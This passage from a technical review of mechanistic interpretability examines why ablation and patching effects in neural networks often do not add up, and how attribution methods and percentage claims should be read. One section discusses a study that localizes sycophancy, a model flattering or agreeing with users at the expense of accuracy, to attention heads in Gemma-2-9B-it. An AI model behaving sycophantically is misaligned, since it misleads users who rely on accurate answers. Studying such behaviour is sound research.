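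Kendiukhov tested eight triplets of features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven triplets the features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. The eighth combined two processes. Kendiukhov zeroed the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the change in features of layer 17, the last layer. The unit is Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation. The redundancy ratio for features A, B and C is

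R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|).

If each feature has an effect of 0.5 alone and the three have an effect of 0.9 together, R is 0.6. The median in an earlier experiment on 20 pairs was 0.74. Triplets whose features shared a process averaged 0.59, and the mixed triplet scored 0.56. Kendiukhov also classified 5,000 instances, each pairing a triplet with one affected feature in layer 17. The effects were subadditive in 4,703 of them (94.1%), additive in 290 (5.8%) and superadditive in seven (0.14%).

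The absolute values in the formula bias these counts toward subadditivity. Suppose one ablation raises a target by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.3. If the effects are exactly additive, the joint effect is 0.2, but the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Additive effects can be miscounted as subadditive in this way, but they never score above 1. Some of the 94.1% may therefore come from effects in opposite directions.

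Kendiukhov interprets the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed. But subadditive pairs alone would cause some fall. Suppose that all effects have the same sign, the three single effects sum to 1, and every pair has a ratio of 0.74. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so the three pair effects sum to 2 × 0.74 = 1.48. With no further interaction among all three features, the joint effect is 1.48 − 1 = 0.48, which is lower than the observed ratios of 0.56 to 0.59. This check is rough because the published ratios are averages over many targets, but it shows no sign of extra redundancy among all three features beyond that within pairs.

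The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information, and that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once. But an AND gate produces subadditive damage under ablation. Interchangeable copies would produce superadditive damage, which Kendiukhov found in only seven instances.

Serial dependence is at least as plausible, since every triplet spans three layers. If the layer-0 feature acts through the layer-5 feature, zeroing the first already removes most of the second. Saturation may also contribute, because the autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features active at each position, so a target that drops out of this group is set to zero and cannot fall further. Checking whether zeroing an early feature also reduces the activations of later ones would help separate these explanations.

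### A classifier for particle jets

Jets are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small Particle Transformer to distinguish top-quark jets from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons. Its first four layers have four attention heads each. The output measure is the log-probability of "top quark" minus that of the alternative, averaged over top-quark jets.

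The experiment covered all 15 pairs of the six heads with the largest zero-ablation sensitivities, zeroing both heads in each pair. The single-head effects inferred from the published sums are 1.51 for L0H1, 1.50 for L1H3, 0.74 for L1H0, 0.73 for L0H2, 0.64 for L1H1 and 0.54 for L3H3.

| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint minus sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same layer** | | | | |
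| L0H1, L0H2 | 2.244 | 0.732 | −1.512 | 0.33 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | 2.236 | 0.738 | −1.498 | 0.33 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | 2.136 | 0.638 | −1.498 | 0.30 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 1.375 | 0.638 | −0.738 | 0.46 |
| **Different layers** | | | | |
| L0H1, L1H3 | 3.011 | 2.570 | −0.441 | 0.85 |
| L0H1, L3H3 | 2.057 | 1.725 | −0.332 | 0.84 |
| L0H1, L1H1 | 2.150 | 1.841 | −0.309 | 0.86 |
| L0H1, L1H0 | 2.250 | 1.943 | −0.307 | 0.86 |
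| L0H2, L1H0 | 1.469 | 1.293 | −0.177 | 0.88 |
| L1H0, L3H3 | 1.282 | 1.151 | −0.131 | 0.90 |
| L0H2, L3H3 | 1.276 | 1.227 | −0.049 | 0.96 |
| L0H2, L1H1 | 1.369 | 1.328 | −0.041 | 0.97 |
| L1H3, L3H3 | 2.043 | 2.019 | −0.024 | 0.99 |
| L1H1, L3H3 | 1.182 | 1.184 | +0.002 | 1.00 |
| L0H2, L1H3 | 2.230 | 2.250 | +0.020 | 1.01 |

The gaps range from −1.512 for L0H1 with L0H2 to +0.020 for L0H2 with L1H3. Rai and Ganguly attribute the large negative gaps to redundancy. They argue that when one head is missing, the other partly compensates because it carries a similar representation. As evidence, they note that the average outputs of L0H1 and L0H2 are nearly parallel, as are those of the three layer-1 heads.

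But compensation of this kind would make the joint effect larger than the sum. Serial dependence can't explain the same-layer gaps either, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't act through each other. Saturation is also unlikely, since other pairs lowered the output measure by as much as 2.57.

A mistake in the code would be a simpler explanation. In all four same-layer pairs, the joint effect equals the smaller of the two single effects to within rounding. For example, L0H1 and L0H2 together have an effect of 0.732, and L0H2 alone has an effect of 0.73. This would happen if the code zeroed only one head per layer, perhaps because the second setting overwrote the first. Rai and Ganguly do not comment on the match, so this explanation is an inference, but four such matches are hard to explain otherwise. Until someone repeats the experiment, these four values are poor evidence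 of redundancy.

Among the other eleven pairs, the ratios run from 0.84 to 1.01. The four largest gaps all involve L0H1, which is in the first layer and could be passing information to the later heads. Patching experiments support this. Restoring L0H1's clean output changed the outputs of the four later heads by 1.19 to 1.45, measured as a distance between output vectors. Restoring L0H2 changed them by 0.85 to 0.90, but its gaps with the same heads are much smaller, so a large influence on a later head doesn't guarantee a large interaction in the classifier's output.

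### Sycophancy heads in Gemma

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026) studied three kinds in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open chat model. They used system prompts to make the model play someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who flatters to win approval, or someone who gives in to avoid conflict. They measured the effect of ablation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after it. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it counts every change in them, whether or not the change affects sycophancy.

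They ablated two groups of heads under each persona.

| Group | Persona | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio | Share of full-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six heads | Warmth | 0.0322 | 0.0057 | 0.18 | Not given |
| Six heads | Approval | 0.0138 | 0.0023 | 0.17 | Not given |
| Six heads | Conflict avoidance | 0.0170 | 0.0041 | 0.24 | Not given |
| Ten heads | Warmth | 0.0723 | 0.0696 | 0.963 | 4.4% |
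| Ten heads | Approval | 0.0350 | 0.0519 | 1.483 | 1.6% |
| Ten heads | Conflict avoidance | 0.0479 | 0.0606 | 1.267 | 1.7% |

The ten heads may interact even though their ratio is 0.963. Jain and colleagues also tested six pairs under the warmth persona, and three had ratios between 1.43 and 1.74 while the other three had ratios between 0.16 and 0.28. If the ten heads include the six-head group, as the paper's labels "TOP-6" and "TOP-10" suggest, the four extra heads raise the sum of single effects by 0.040 but the joint effect by 0.064. The ratio for all ten would then be close to 1 because the superadditive effect of adding the four heads roughly offsets the strong subadditivity of the six.

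Jain and colleagues call the pairs with high ratios synergistic. They describe the heads in the low-ratio pairs as redundant and as "mutually substitutable backup heads", but backups would have produced ratios above 1. A simple chain would not explain the low ratios either. The single effects of L22H3 and L18H5 sum to 0.015, so at least one of the heads must have an effect of 0.0075 or more. Ablating both has an effect of only 0.002, so ablating the other head undoes most of that damage.

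Joint and summed effects could differ even without any interaction between components, because for small changes the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two ablations each give a divergence of 0.01 alone, and their effects on the logits are exactly additive. If both change the logits in exactly the same way, ablating both doubles the change and gives 0.04, so the ratio of joint to summed effect is 2. If the changes are unrelated, the joint divergence is 0.02 and the ratio is 1. If they are opposite, they cancel and the ratio is 0.

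All six pair ratios lie between 0 and 2, and ten heads could reach a ratio of 10 in the same way. The ratios may therefore reflect whether the heads push the prediction in the same direction more than whether they depend on each other. Comparing the logit changes before squaring them would settle this.

The effects are also very small. The ten heads reach at most 4.4% of the full-layer effect, which is the divergence caused by zeroing a layer's whole output. For the approval persona, the joint effect exceeds the sum by 0.017, or about 0.5% of the full-layer effect. The percentage is higher for warmth mostly because the full-layer effect is smaller. Judging by the percentages, the full-layer effect under warmth is half that under approval, while the joint effect is only about a third larger.

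The table below puts the four studies side by side.

| Model and source | Components | Intervention | Output measure | Single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting transformer, Ye | Two Hidden Heroes | Ablation | Exact-match accuracy, in points | Not given | 32.0 | Unknown |
| Sorting transformer, Ye | Two Gradient Bloats | Ablation | Exact-match accuracy, in points | Not given | −3.5 (accuracy rose) | Unknown |
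| Geneformer, Kendiukhov | Pairs of features | Zeroing | Cohen's d of later features | Vary by target | Vary by target | 0.74 |
| Geneformer, Kendiukhov | Triplets of features | Zeroing | Cohen's d of layer-17 features | Vary by target | Vary by target | 0.56–0.59 |
| Particle Transformer, Rai and Ganguly | Eleven pairs of heads in different layers | Zeroing | Difference in log-probability | 0.54–1.51; sums 1.18–3.01 | 1.15–2.57 | 0.84–1.01 |
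| Particle Transformer, Rai and Ganguly | Four pairs of heads in the same layer | Zeroing, possibly of one head only | Difference in log-probability | 0.64–1.51; sums 1.38–2.24 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.30–0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, Jain and colleagues | Six heads | Ablation | KL divergence | Sums 0.014–0.032 | 0.002–0.006 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, Jain and colleagues | Ten heads | Ablation | KL divergence | Sums 0.035–0.072 | 0.052–0.070 | 0.96–1.48 |

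## Attributions that are built to add up

Single effects can sum to much more or much less than the joint effect. Some methods, such as direct logit attribution, produce scores that add up by design. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what total they add up to and how the method handles interaction terms.

There can be many of these terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of any set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For three components,

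E({1, 2, 3}) = E({1}) + E({2}) + E({3}) + I({1, 2}) + I({1, 3}) + I({2, 3}) + I({1, 2, 3}),

where I({1, 2, 3}) is whatever the other six terms leave over. A list of three scores has no separate place for the last four terms, so a method must either drop them or merge them into the scores.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating all the single effects at once from gradients, which here measure how fast the logit difference changes as a component's output changes. For noising, the score of component i is

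gᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ′) · ∂Y/∂cᵢ,

where cᵢ is its output on the clean prompt, cᵢ′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient comes from the clean run. A positive score predicts a drop in the logit difference. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times cheaper than patching every head at every position.

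To see what the scores sum to, it helps to use a function from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. F(t) is the logit difference after the analyst shifts each component's output by a fraction tᵢ of the distance from its clean to its counterfactual value and lets the later layers recompute. For small shifts,

F(0) − F(t) ≈ Σ tᵢgᵢ.

When tᵢ is 1 for every member of a set, the sum of their scores is a first-order prediction of the joint effect. The prediction omits the interaction terms, because they depend on products of two or more shifts. It also omits any curvature in the response to a single component.

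Even without curvature, the prediction can be wrong for components in different layers. Suppose an early head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and a later head copies that output. The logit difference is the early head's output plus twice the later head's, so it is 3 on the clean prompt. The early head scores 3, including 2 that comes through the later head, and the later head scores 2. The scores sum to 5, but patching both heads lowers the logit difference by 3.

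Both scores match the single effects exactly, and the network is linear. Their sum is still too large, because patching the later head overwrites its output and so removes the early head's effect through it. F instead adds a shift to whatever the later head recomputes, and the joint effect of such shifts is 5. Nanda therefore warns that one can add the scores of heads in the same layer, but not those of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8.

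The single scores also have errors. In Nanda's test on the Mary-and-John task, they were accurate for head outputs but poor for the first MLP and for patches of the whole residual stream, which are much larger changes. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the method misses important components. First, attention weights can be saturated, so that a small change in a query or key has no effect on them even though the full patch would change them a lot. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in one of them can make the estimated total far too small.

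The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights and repeats the gradient calculation with one layer's gradients removed at a time. It then averages the absolute values of the results. This helps find important components but discards the signs, so the final scores no longer sum to a predicted joint effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a small GPT-2 example, and that on a single prompt many errors had the same sign. Errors with the same sign accumulate when the estimates are added. If the method overestimates each of 100 components by 0.01, the total is too high by 1. To correct for this, they measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the highest-scoring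 components exactly. The correction brings the scores closer to the single effects, but Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects don't guarantee that a circuit will behave as expected under a joint intervention.

Another approach averages the gradient over several points between the clean and counterfactual runs, as in EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani use. If the components' outputs move together in a straight line from their clean to their counterfactual values, the resulting scores sum exactly to the effect of the full move. The product of two components then contributes equally to both scores. EAP-IG moves the model's inputs along the line instead, so its sum need not be exact. The endpoint also matters. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests attributions in a visual model based on a map of neural wiring, concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the replacement value used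 to compute them.

### A check in Llama-3.1-70B

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared attribution patching with exact single-head patching in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They patched each head's average clean output into prompts with scrambled patterns and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

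The estimated and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, and the two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the Spearman correlation over all heads was only 0.60. A few heads with large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to heads whose effects are near zero. The estimates are therefore good for finding the strongest heads, but Pinier and colleagues say the full rankings are not interchangeable.

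This check compares two measurements of one head at a time, so it does not test whether the heads' effects add up. Even perfect agreement would show only that the gradients reproduce each head's individual effect. In GPT-2 small, the exact individual effects of the name mover heads and their backups sum to only about half of their joint effect.

Pinier and colleagues also zeroed growing sets of heads in order of their patching scores. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to below the 25% chance level after they zeroed 125 heads. This supports the ranking, but they did not compare the drop with the sum of the heads' scores. As they point out, zeroing also differs from patching because it removes sets of heads while the model runs on clean prompts.

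### Regression on random ablations

Scores can also come from joint ablations in the first place. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fit them to the results of many random ablations, mostly in image classifiers:

1. Choose the components, the kind of ablation and an output measure. They zeroed weights and measured the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any other class.
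2. Draw a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, ablate the whole set and record the output for one image.
3. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times for the same image.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components remain. Each component's coefficient is its score.
5. Predict the output after a new joint ablation by adding the scores of the remaining components to the regression's intercept.

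Shah and colleagues tested the predictions on random ablations not used in the fit. They compared these predictions with those made by ablating each component alone and summing the effects. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over images.

| Network | Components | Fraction ablated in the fit | Regression, same fraction | Regression, larger fraction | Sum of single effects, same fraction as the fit |
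|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.68 (at 15%) | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.48 (at 10%) | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.58 (at 10%) | 0.65 |

In all three networks, fitting scores to joint ablations gave better predictions than adding up single effects. But the predictions are far from exact. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 56% of the variance, and the correlations fall as the ablations grow larger than those used in the fit. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for such networks, and justify using one by how well it predicts.

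The regression also does not determine the sum of the scores. Every ablation in the fit removes the same number of components, so adding a constant to every score and lowering the intercept to match would leave the fitted predictions unchanged. Predictions for sets of another size would all shift by the same amount, which would not affect correlations computed within that size. Raising each of the 2,306 scores in ResNet-18 by 0.001 would raise their sum by 2.3 without changing any of the reported correlations. The data determine the differences between scores, but a component's percentage share of the total depends on how the fitting procedure chooses among equally good solutions. Varying the number of ablated components would remove this ambiguity.

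### Why the ablation ratio matters

Interaction terms do enter the fitted scores, by an amount that depends on how many components the analyst ablates at once. In a simplified case, each component has an independent probability p of ablation and only pairs interact. The best-fitting score is then

E({i}) + p Σⱼ I({i, j}).

When component i is missing, component j is also missing in a fraction p of cases, so the score includes a fraction p of their interaction term.

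Take an OR network, which scores 1 point if either of its two heads is intact. Each single effect is 0 and the interaction term is +1, so each head scores p. In an AND network, which needs both heads to score the point, each single effect is 1 and the interaction term is −1, so each head scores 1 − p. At a ratio p of 5%, each head scores 0.05 in the OR network and 0.95 in the AND network. At 75%, the order reverses even though the networks are the same, with each head scoring 0.75 in the OR network and 0.25 in the AND network.

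In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) chose a high ratio for this kind of regression. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture. To ablate a head, they replaced the keys and values it reads from the image with averages over 100 images. When they ablated heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases.

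They then ablated 75% of the heads at a time, 10,000 times for each picture, and fitted the regression to 80% of the results. On the other 20%, the predictions explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model, with correlations above 0.88. Ranking heads by these scores instead of by their single effects also identified smaller sets that could preserve the answer.

The formula suggests that a high ablation ratio includes more of each interaction in the scores, although Kim and colleagues say that ablating many heads at once mitigates the interactions between them. Backup heads therefore score higher, because the heads they back up are usually missing. Kim and colleagues tried ratios from 12.5% to 87.5%, and those above 50% identified the smallest sufficient sets. A high ratio is therefore useful for finding heads that can do the task when most others are gone. But the held-out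 ablations also removed 75% of the heads, so the good fit does not show that the scores predict the effect of removing one or five heads from an intact model.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single set size by learning a ranking of components from sets of many sizes. On average, their method outperformed attribution baselines at finding small circuits. It ranks components but does not divide a joint effect among them.

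### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games in which players cooperate. To apply them here, an analyst ablates the components one after another and credits each with the extra damage it causes. Since the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value averages it over all n! possible orders of n components:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [E(P ∪ {i}) − E(P)],

where P is the set of components ablated before i in a given order.

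Shapley values sum to the joint effect of ablating all n components (completeness). Components with interchangeable effects receive equal values (symmetry), and a component whose ablation never changes the output receives zero (the dummy axiom). If one output measure is the sum of two others, each component's value for that measure is the sum of its values for the other two (additivity). Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

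The rule also divides each interaction term equally among its members. As the analyst works through an order, the interaction term of a set contributes to the damage only when its last member is ablated, so that member receives the whole term. Over all orders, each member comes last equally often. Therefore

φᵢ = E({i}) + ½ × (pair terms containing i) + ⅓ × (triple terms containing i) + …

In the OR network each head gets 0 + ½ = ½, and in the AND network each gets 1 − ½ = ½. The table compares this with the other methods. Its attribution patching values are based on an output of h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂ for OR and h₁h₂ for AND, where each h is 1 with the head intact and 0 without it.

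| Score of each head | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Single effect | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
| Regression, 5% ablated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Regression, 75% ablated | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the joint effect of 1 in both networks, but they are also the only scores that are the same in both. When each head has a Shapley value of one half, ablating just one head could either do nothing or destroy the answer.

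The same thing happens with the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small. If we treat each group as one player, their single effects are 0.28 and 0.30 and the interaction term is 0.72, so their Shapley values are 0.64 and 0.66. The name movers' share is 49%, halfway between their shares when ablated first and last. But zeroing the name movers alone has an effect less than half as large as their Shapley value.

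A small Shapley value can also be the average of large effects with opposite signs. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' patching experiment, the 118 heads outside the circuit have a Shapley share of 5%, the average of 39% when they come first and −29% when they come after the circuit.

One solution is to report interactions separately. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, does so because Shapley values do not directly represent non-additive dependence. It measures how much the joint effect of supplying two blocks of input differs from the sum of their individual effects, averaged over different sets of other blocks. Positive values suggest that the blocks complement each other, and negative values suggest that they are redundant. The signs are reversed for ablation because it removes parts instead of adding them.

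### The cost of Shapley values

An exact calculation requires the effect of every subset of components. The five components of a language-model agent in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) have 32 subsets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which requires only eight. Twenty components would require about a million runs, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require about 2 × 10⁴³.

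For larger networks, analysts can average over a random sample of orders. Each order takes one run per component, so 1,000 orders of 144 heads take 144,000 runs. Because every step starts from the result of the previous one, the credits within each order sum exactly to the joint effect, and so do the averages, however few orders the analyst samples. In the OR network, a single order gives one head 0 and the other 1, so the total is right but both values are wrong. Analysts therefore have to judge precision by how much each component's credit varies between orders.

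Shapley values also depend on the choice of ablation. Zeroing and patching gave very different shares in the earlier additive example, and Shapley values would reproduce both results because there are no interaction terms to divide.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace the effects of internal features on each other and on the output. They are usually built from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate an MLP layer using a small number of active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active.

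*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to make the effects linear. The analyst replaces the MLPs with transcoders and adds error terms to correct the transcoders' mistakes on the prompt being studied. The replacement model then matches the original model's output, but only on that prompt. Next, the analyst fixes the attention patterns and the divisors of the normalization layers at their values on that prompt.

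With an attention pattern fixed, a head just takes a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, using constant weights. With its divisor fixed, normalization multiplies by a constant. Everything between two features is now a linear operation, which one matrix J can represent. If source feature s has activation zₛ and decoder vector dₛ, and target feature t has encoder vector eₜ, the direct effect of s on t is

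zₛ × (eₜ · J dₛ).

Some transcoder features write to several later layers, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sums their effects over those layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states that a feature's input before its activation function exactly equals the sum of its incoming attributions. That sum includes attributions from the error terms, which no feature explains.

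The sum is exact for a feature's input but not for its activation. Suppose a feature receives +3 from one source and −2 from another, and passes on only positive values. Its input and activation are both 1. Removing the first source changes the input to −2 and the activation to 0. The activation drops by only 1, although that source's attribution is 3.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out more, because the graph then omits any effect a feature has on where heads attend. Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.9 and copies a signal of 2 from that position, contributing 1.8. The graph attributes the whole 1.8 to features at the "Mary" position, even if a feature elsewhere raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.9. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with frozen attention would miss that influence. Nanda suggests that backup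 heads respond to an ablation by attending to a different name, which the graph would also miss.

So the interaction between a signal and the attention that selects it is attributed entirely to the signal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which builds similar graphs from parts of a model's weights, calls such attributions local measures. They depend on the prompt, and when attention is saturated, they may not reflect how the parts interact more generally.

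### Exact sums and new predictions

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) defend additive scores as conventions. Their survey covers methods that attribute a prediction to input features, but the argument applies equally to components. They say it is usually wrong to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because each defines importance through its own assumptions. An analyst who states those assumptions can still rank components, compare models or prompts on the same basis, and make predictions.

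They also note that completeness is a theorem about a method and doesn't depend on the dataset or architecture. It therefore holds for every model, which helps the defence but also means that an exact sum can't be evidence that a particular network is additive. For example, Shapley values add up exactly in the OR and AND networks, where the heads' effects do not.

To test whether the scores describe the network's behaviour, the analyst uses them to predict the effects of joint interventions that played no part in computing them. The analyst fixes the replacement values, the prompts and the scores, then ablates new sets of components and compares each actual effect with the predicted one. The comparison should include the size of the errors, because predictions that are all half the actual effect can still have a correlation of 1 with it. It should also include the sum of single effects as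 a baseline, as Shah and colleagues do, to show whether the more elaborate scores predict any better.

The new sets must differ from the set whose effect the method already reproduces. Shapley values for the name movers and backups necessarily add up to 1.30, the effect of zeroing both groups. The informative test is to zero each group alone. The Shapley values wrongly predict effects of 0.64 and 0.66, while the actual effects are 0.28 and 0.30.

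The result also depends on how the analyst draws the sets. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that any such metric is an average over a particular population of interventions. If each ablation removes a random 5% of the components, both members of a given pair are missing in only about one ablation in 400, so scores could predict well on average while being badly wrong about that pair. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, for example, a random set of eleven heads was roughly additive, although the name movers and backups were not. A test on random sets alone would probably have missed the non-additivity, so the held-out sets need to include the components the claim is about, ablated separately and together.

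## What percentage claims say and what they are taken to say

Researchers often summarise an ablation or patching experiment with a percentage, saying for example that a set of heads recovers 80% of an effect or that one head accounts for 60% of it. Readers may take this to be the heads' share of the behaviour and assume that the rest belongs to other components. Whether that reading is correct depends on the numerator and denominator the researchers chose, which vary a good deal even among recent papers.

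### Numerators and denominators

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, adds two numbers below 100. They denoised components at the last position, using pairs of sums with different answers, and measured how much the logit of the clean answer rose. They then ranked the 448 attention heads by their individual effects and patched the highest-ranked heads together in growing sets. Patching the top 17 heads raised the logit 80% as much as patching all 448, and patching the top 20 raised it 83.9% as much.

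The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both joint effects, so the figure does not depend on single effects adding up. But it compares heads only with other heads. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs influence addition more than the heads do, and they used a separate denominator for the MLPs, the effect of patching all 28. Patching 11 of them reaches 95% of that effect. Because the denominators differ, 83.9% and 95% can't be used to work out how much of the answer depends on heads and how much on MLPs.

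The same paper contains three more figures of about 80%, each with its own denominator. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced most of the top 20 heads' outputs with approximations from their proposed algorithm, they kept almost 80% of those heads' effect, or about 67% of the effect of all 448 heads. Roughly 700 neurons reach 80% of the direct effect of the 4,587 most influential ones. When they mean-ablated all neurons except those 4,587 (about 1% of the total), GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

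Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, counted changed answers instead of measuring logits. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They kept the examples where a model gave both colours correctly, such as "red" when asked what colour a strawberry usually is and "blue" when asked about the one in the picture. They then zeroed a group of heads that patching had linked to the choice between the two colours. An example counted as flipped if the model now gave the pictured colour when asked for the usual one.

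In PaliGemma 3B, zeroing eight heads together flips 116 of 121 examples. Lietzow and colleagues write that one of these heads, L15H7, "alone accounts for 60.3% of the group effect". The published rates imply that zeroing L15H7 alone flips 71 examples, 70 of which are among the 116, and 70/116 is 60.3%. The remaining example flips when only L15H7 is zeroed but not when all eight heads are.

In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing 21 heads together flips 145 of 212 examples. For 85.5% of those 145, zeroing any single head leaves the answer unchanged. Lietzow and colleagues call this redundancy, but the count does not establish that the heads compensate for each other. Zeroing single heads still lowered the right answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. As with accuracy in the sorting transformers, losses that add up exactly can together change an answer even if none does so alone. Measuring the joint loss in logits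 would distinguish redundancy from simple addition.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a small model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. When they moved each name onto another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya often followed the name, which they call the name shortcut. They mean-ablated each of its 448 heads one at a time and measured the drop in the name gap, which is the score of the option with the right name minus the score of the option with the right description. The ten largest drops add up to 29% of the sum of all the positive drops.

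The denominator of the 29% figure is a sum over hundreds of separate ablations, not the result of any one experiment, and it leaves out every head whose ablation widened the gap. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the positive effects sum to 10, the negative effects to −4 and the top ten heads' effects to 2.9. The top ten then make up 29% of the positive sum but 48% of the net sum. The paper's list of key findings omits the word "positive" and gives the 29% as a share of "the summed effect".

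Khan and colleagues also ablated the ten heads together, but they measured how often the model followed the name on question types they had not used to choose the heads.

| How the names moved | Shortcut rate before | After ablating the ten heads | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each to the next option | 75.0% | 66.9% | 11% |
| First two exchanged | 74.3% | 68.9% | 7% |
| Random rearrangement | 42.5% | 30.0% | 29% |

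The 29% in the last row matches the ten heads' share of the summed effects only by coincidence. One figure compares logits and the other compares counts of answers, and they come from different questions. The last two rows are also based on only about 60 and 80 questions. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the ten heads' joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their single effects. Finding out would require ablating the ten heads together and measuring the name gap on the original questions.

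In the joint ablations, the shortcut rate did not fall in proportion to the summed effects. Ablating the top five heads lowered the rate in the first row to 66.2%, slightly lower than ablating ten did. Ablating twenty heads, whose effects make up 44% of the positive sum, lowered it only to 65.0%, and ablating forty lowered it to 40.6%.

### Inferences from a percentage

When 17 heads recover 80% of an effect, the other 431 could still recover far more than the 20% a reader would naturally assign to them, if some of them carry the same information as the 17. Only patching those 431 together would show how much they recover, and Kantamneni and Tegmark do not report doing so.

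Khan and colleagues found a case like this when they copied parameters into their fine-tuned model from a version trained to resist misleading names. Copying all the parameters cut the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 14.4%. Copying only the first 14 layers achieved 66% of that reduction, but this doesn't leave only 34% for the other 14 layers, since copying those alone achieved 65%.

Part of a remainder may also belong to no single component. In PaliGemma, zeroing L15H7 leaves 46 of the 116 answers unchanged. Zeroing one of the other seven heads flips five of these, but the other 41 change only when several heads are zeroed at once. Some percentages cannot meaningfully be subtracted from 100. The Mary-and-John circuit has 129% of the effect of all heads in GPT-2 small, and the core shares of just over 50% are measured on a scale that runs to 200%.

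Adding shares fails for similar reasons. Zeroing L20H3, another of PaliGemma's eight heads, flips 44 examples, or between 34% and 38% of the group effect. Adding L15H7's 60.3% makes the two heads appear to explain nearly the whole effect, because the sum counts twice at least 34 examples that flip when either head is zeroed alone. Only 75 of the 116 examples, or 65%, flip under at least one single-head ablation.

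The shares can also sum to less than 100%. They sum to 131% for the first pair of models, but when Khan and colleagues repeated the parameter copying with a second pair, the two halves achieved 21% and 45% of the reduction, leaving about a third unexplained. Khan and colleagues warn against using these shares to locate the fix, because the two halves of each model were trained together.

A percentage from patching is a poor guide to what removing the components would do. L9H9 in GPT-2 small, for example, had very different noising and denoising scores. The 80% for GPT-J comes from restoring an answer, and removing the 17 heads from a clean run would be a different experiment.

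L15H7's 60.3% was measured by ablating the head, so on the same examples it predicts how many of the group's flips that ablation alone will reproduce. It does not mean that the ablation removes 60.3% of the right answer's lead, because even a small reduction can flip many answers if their leads are narrow.

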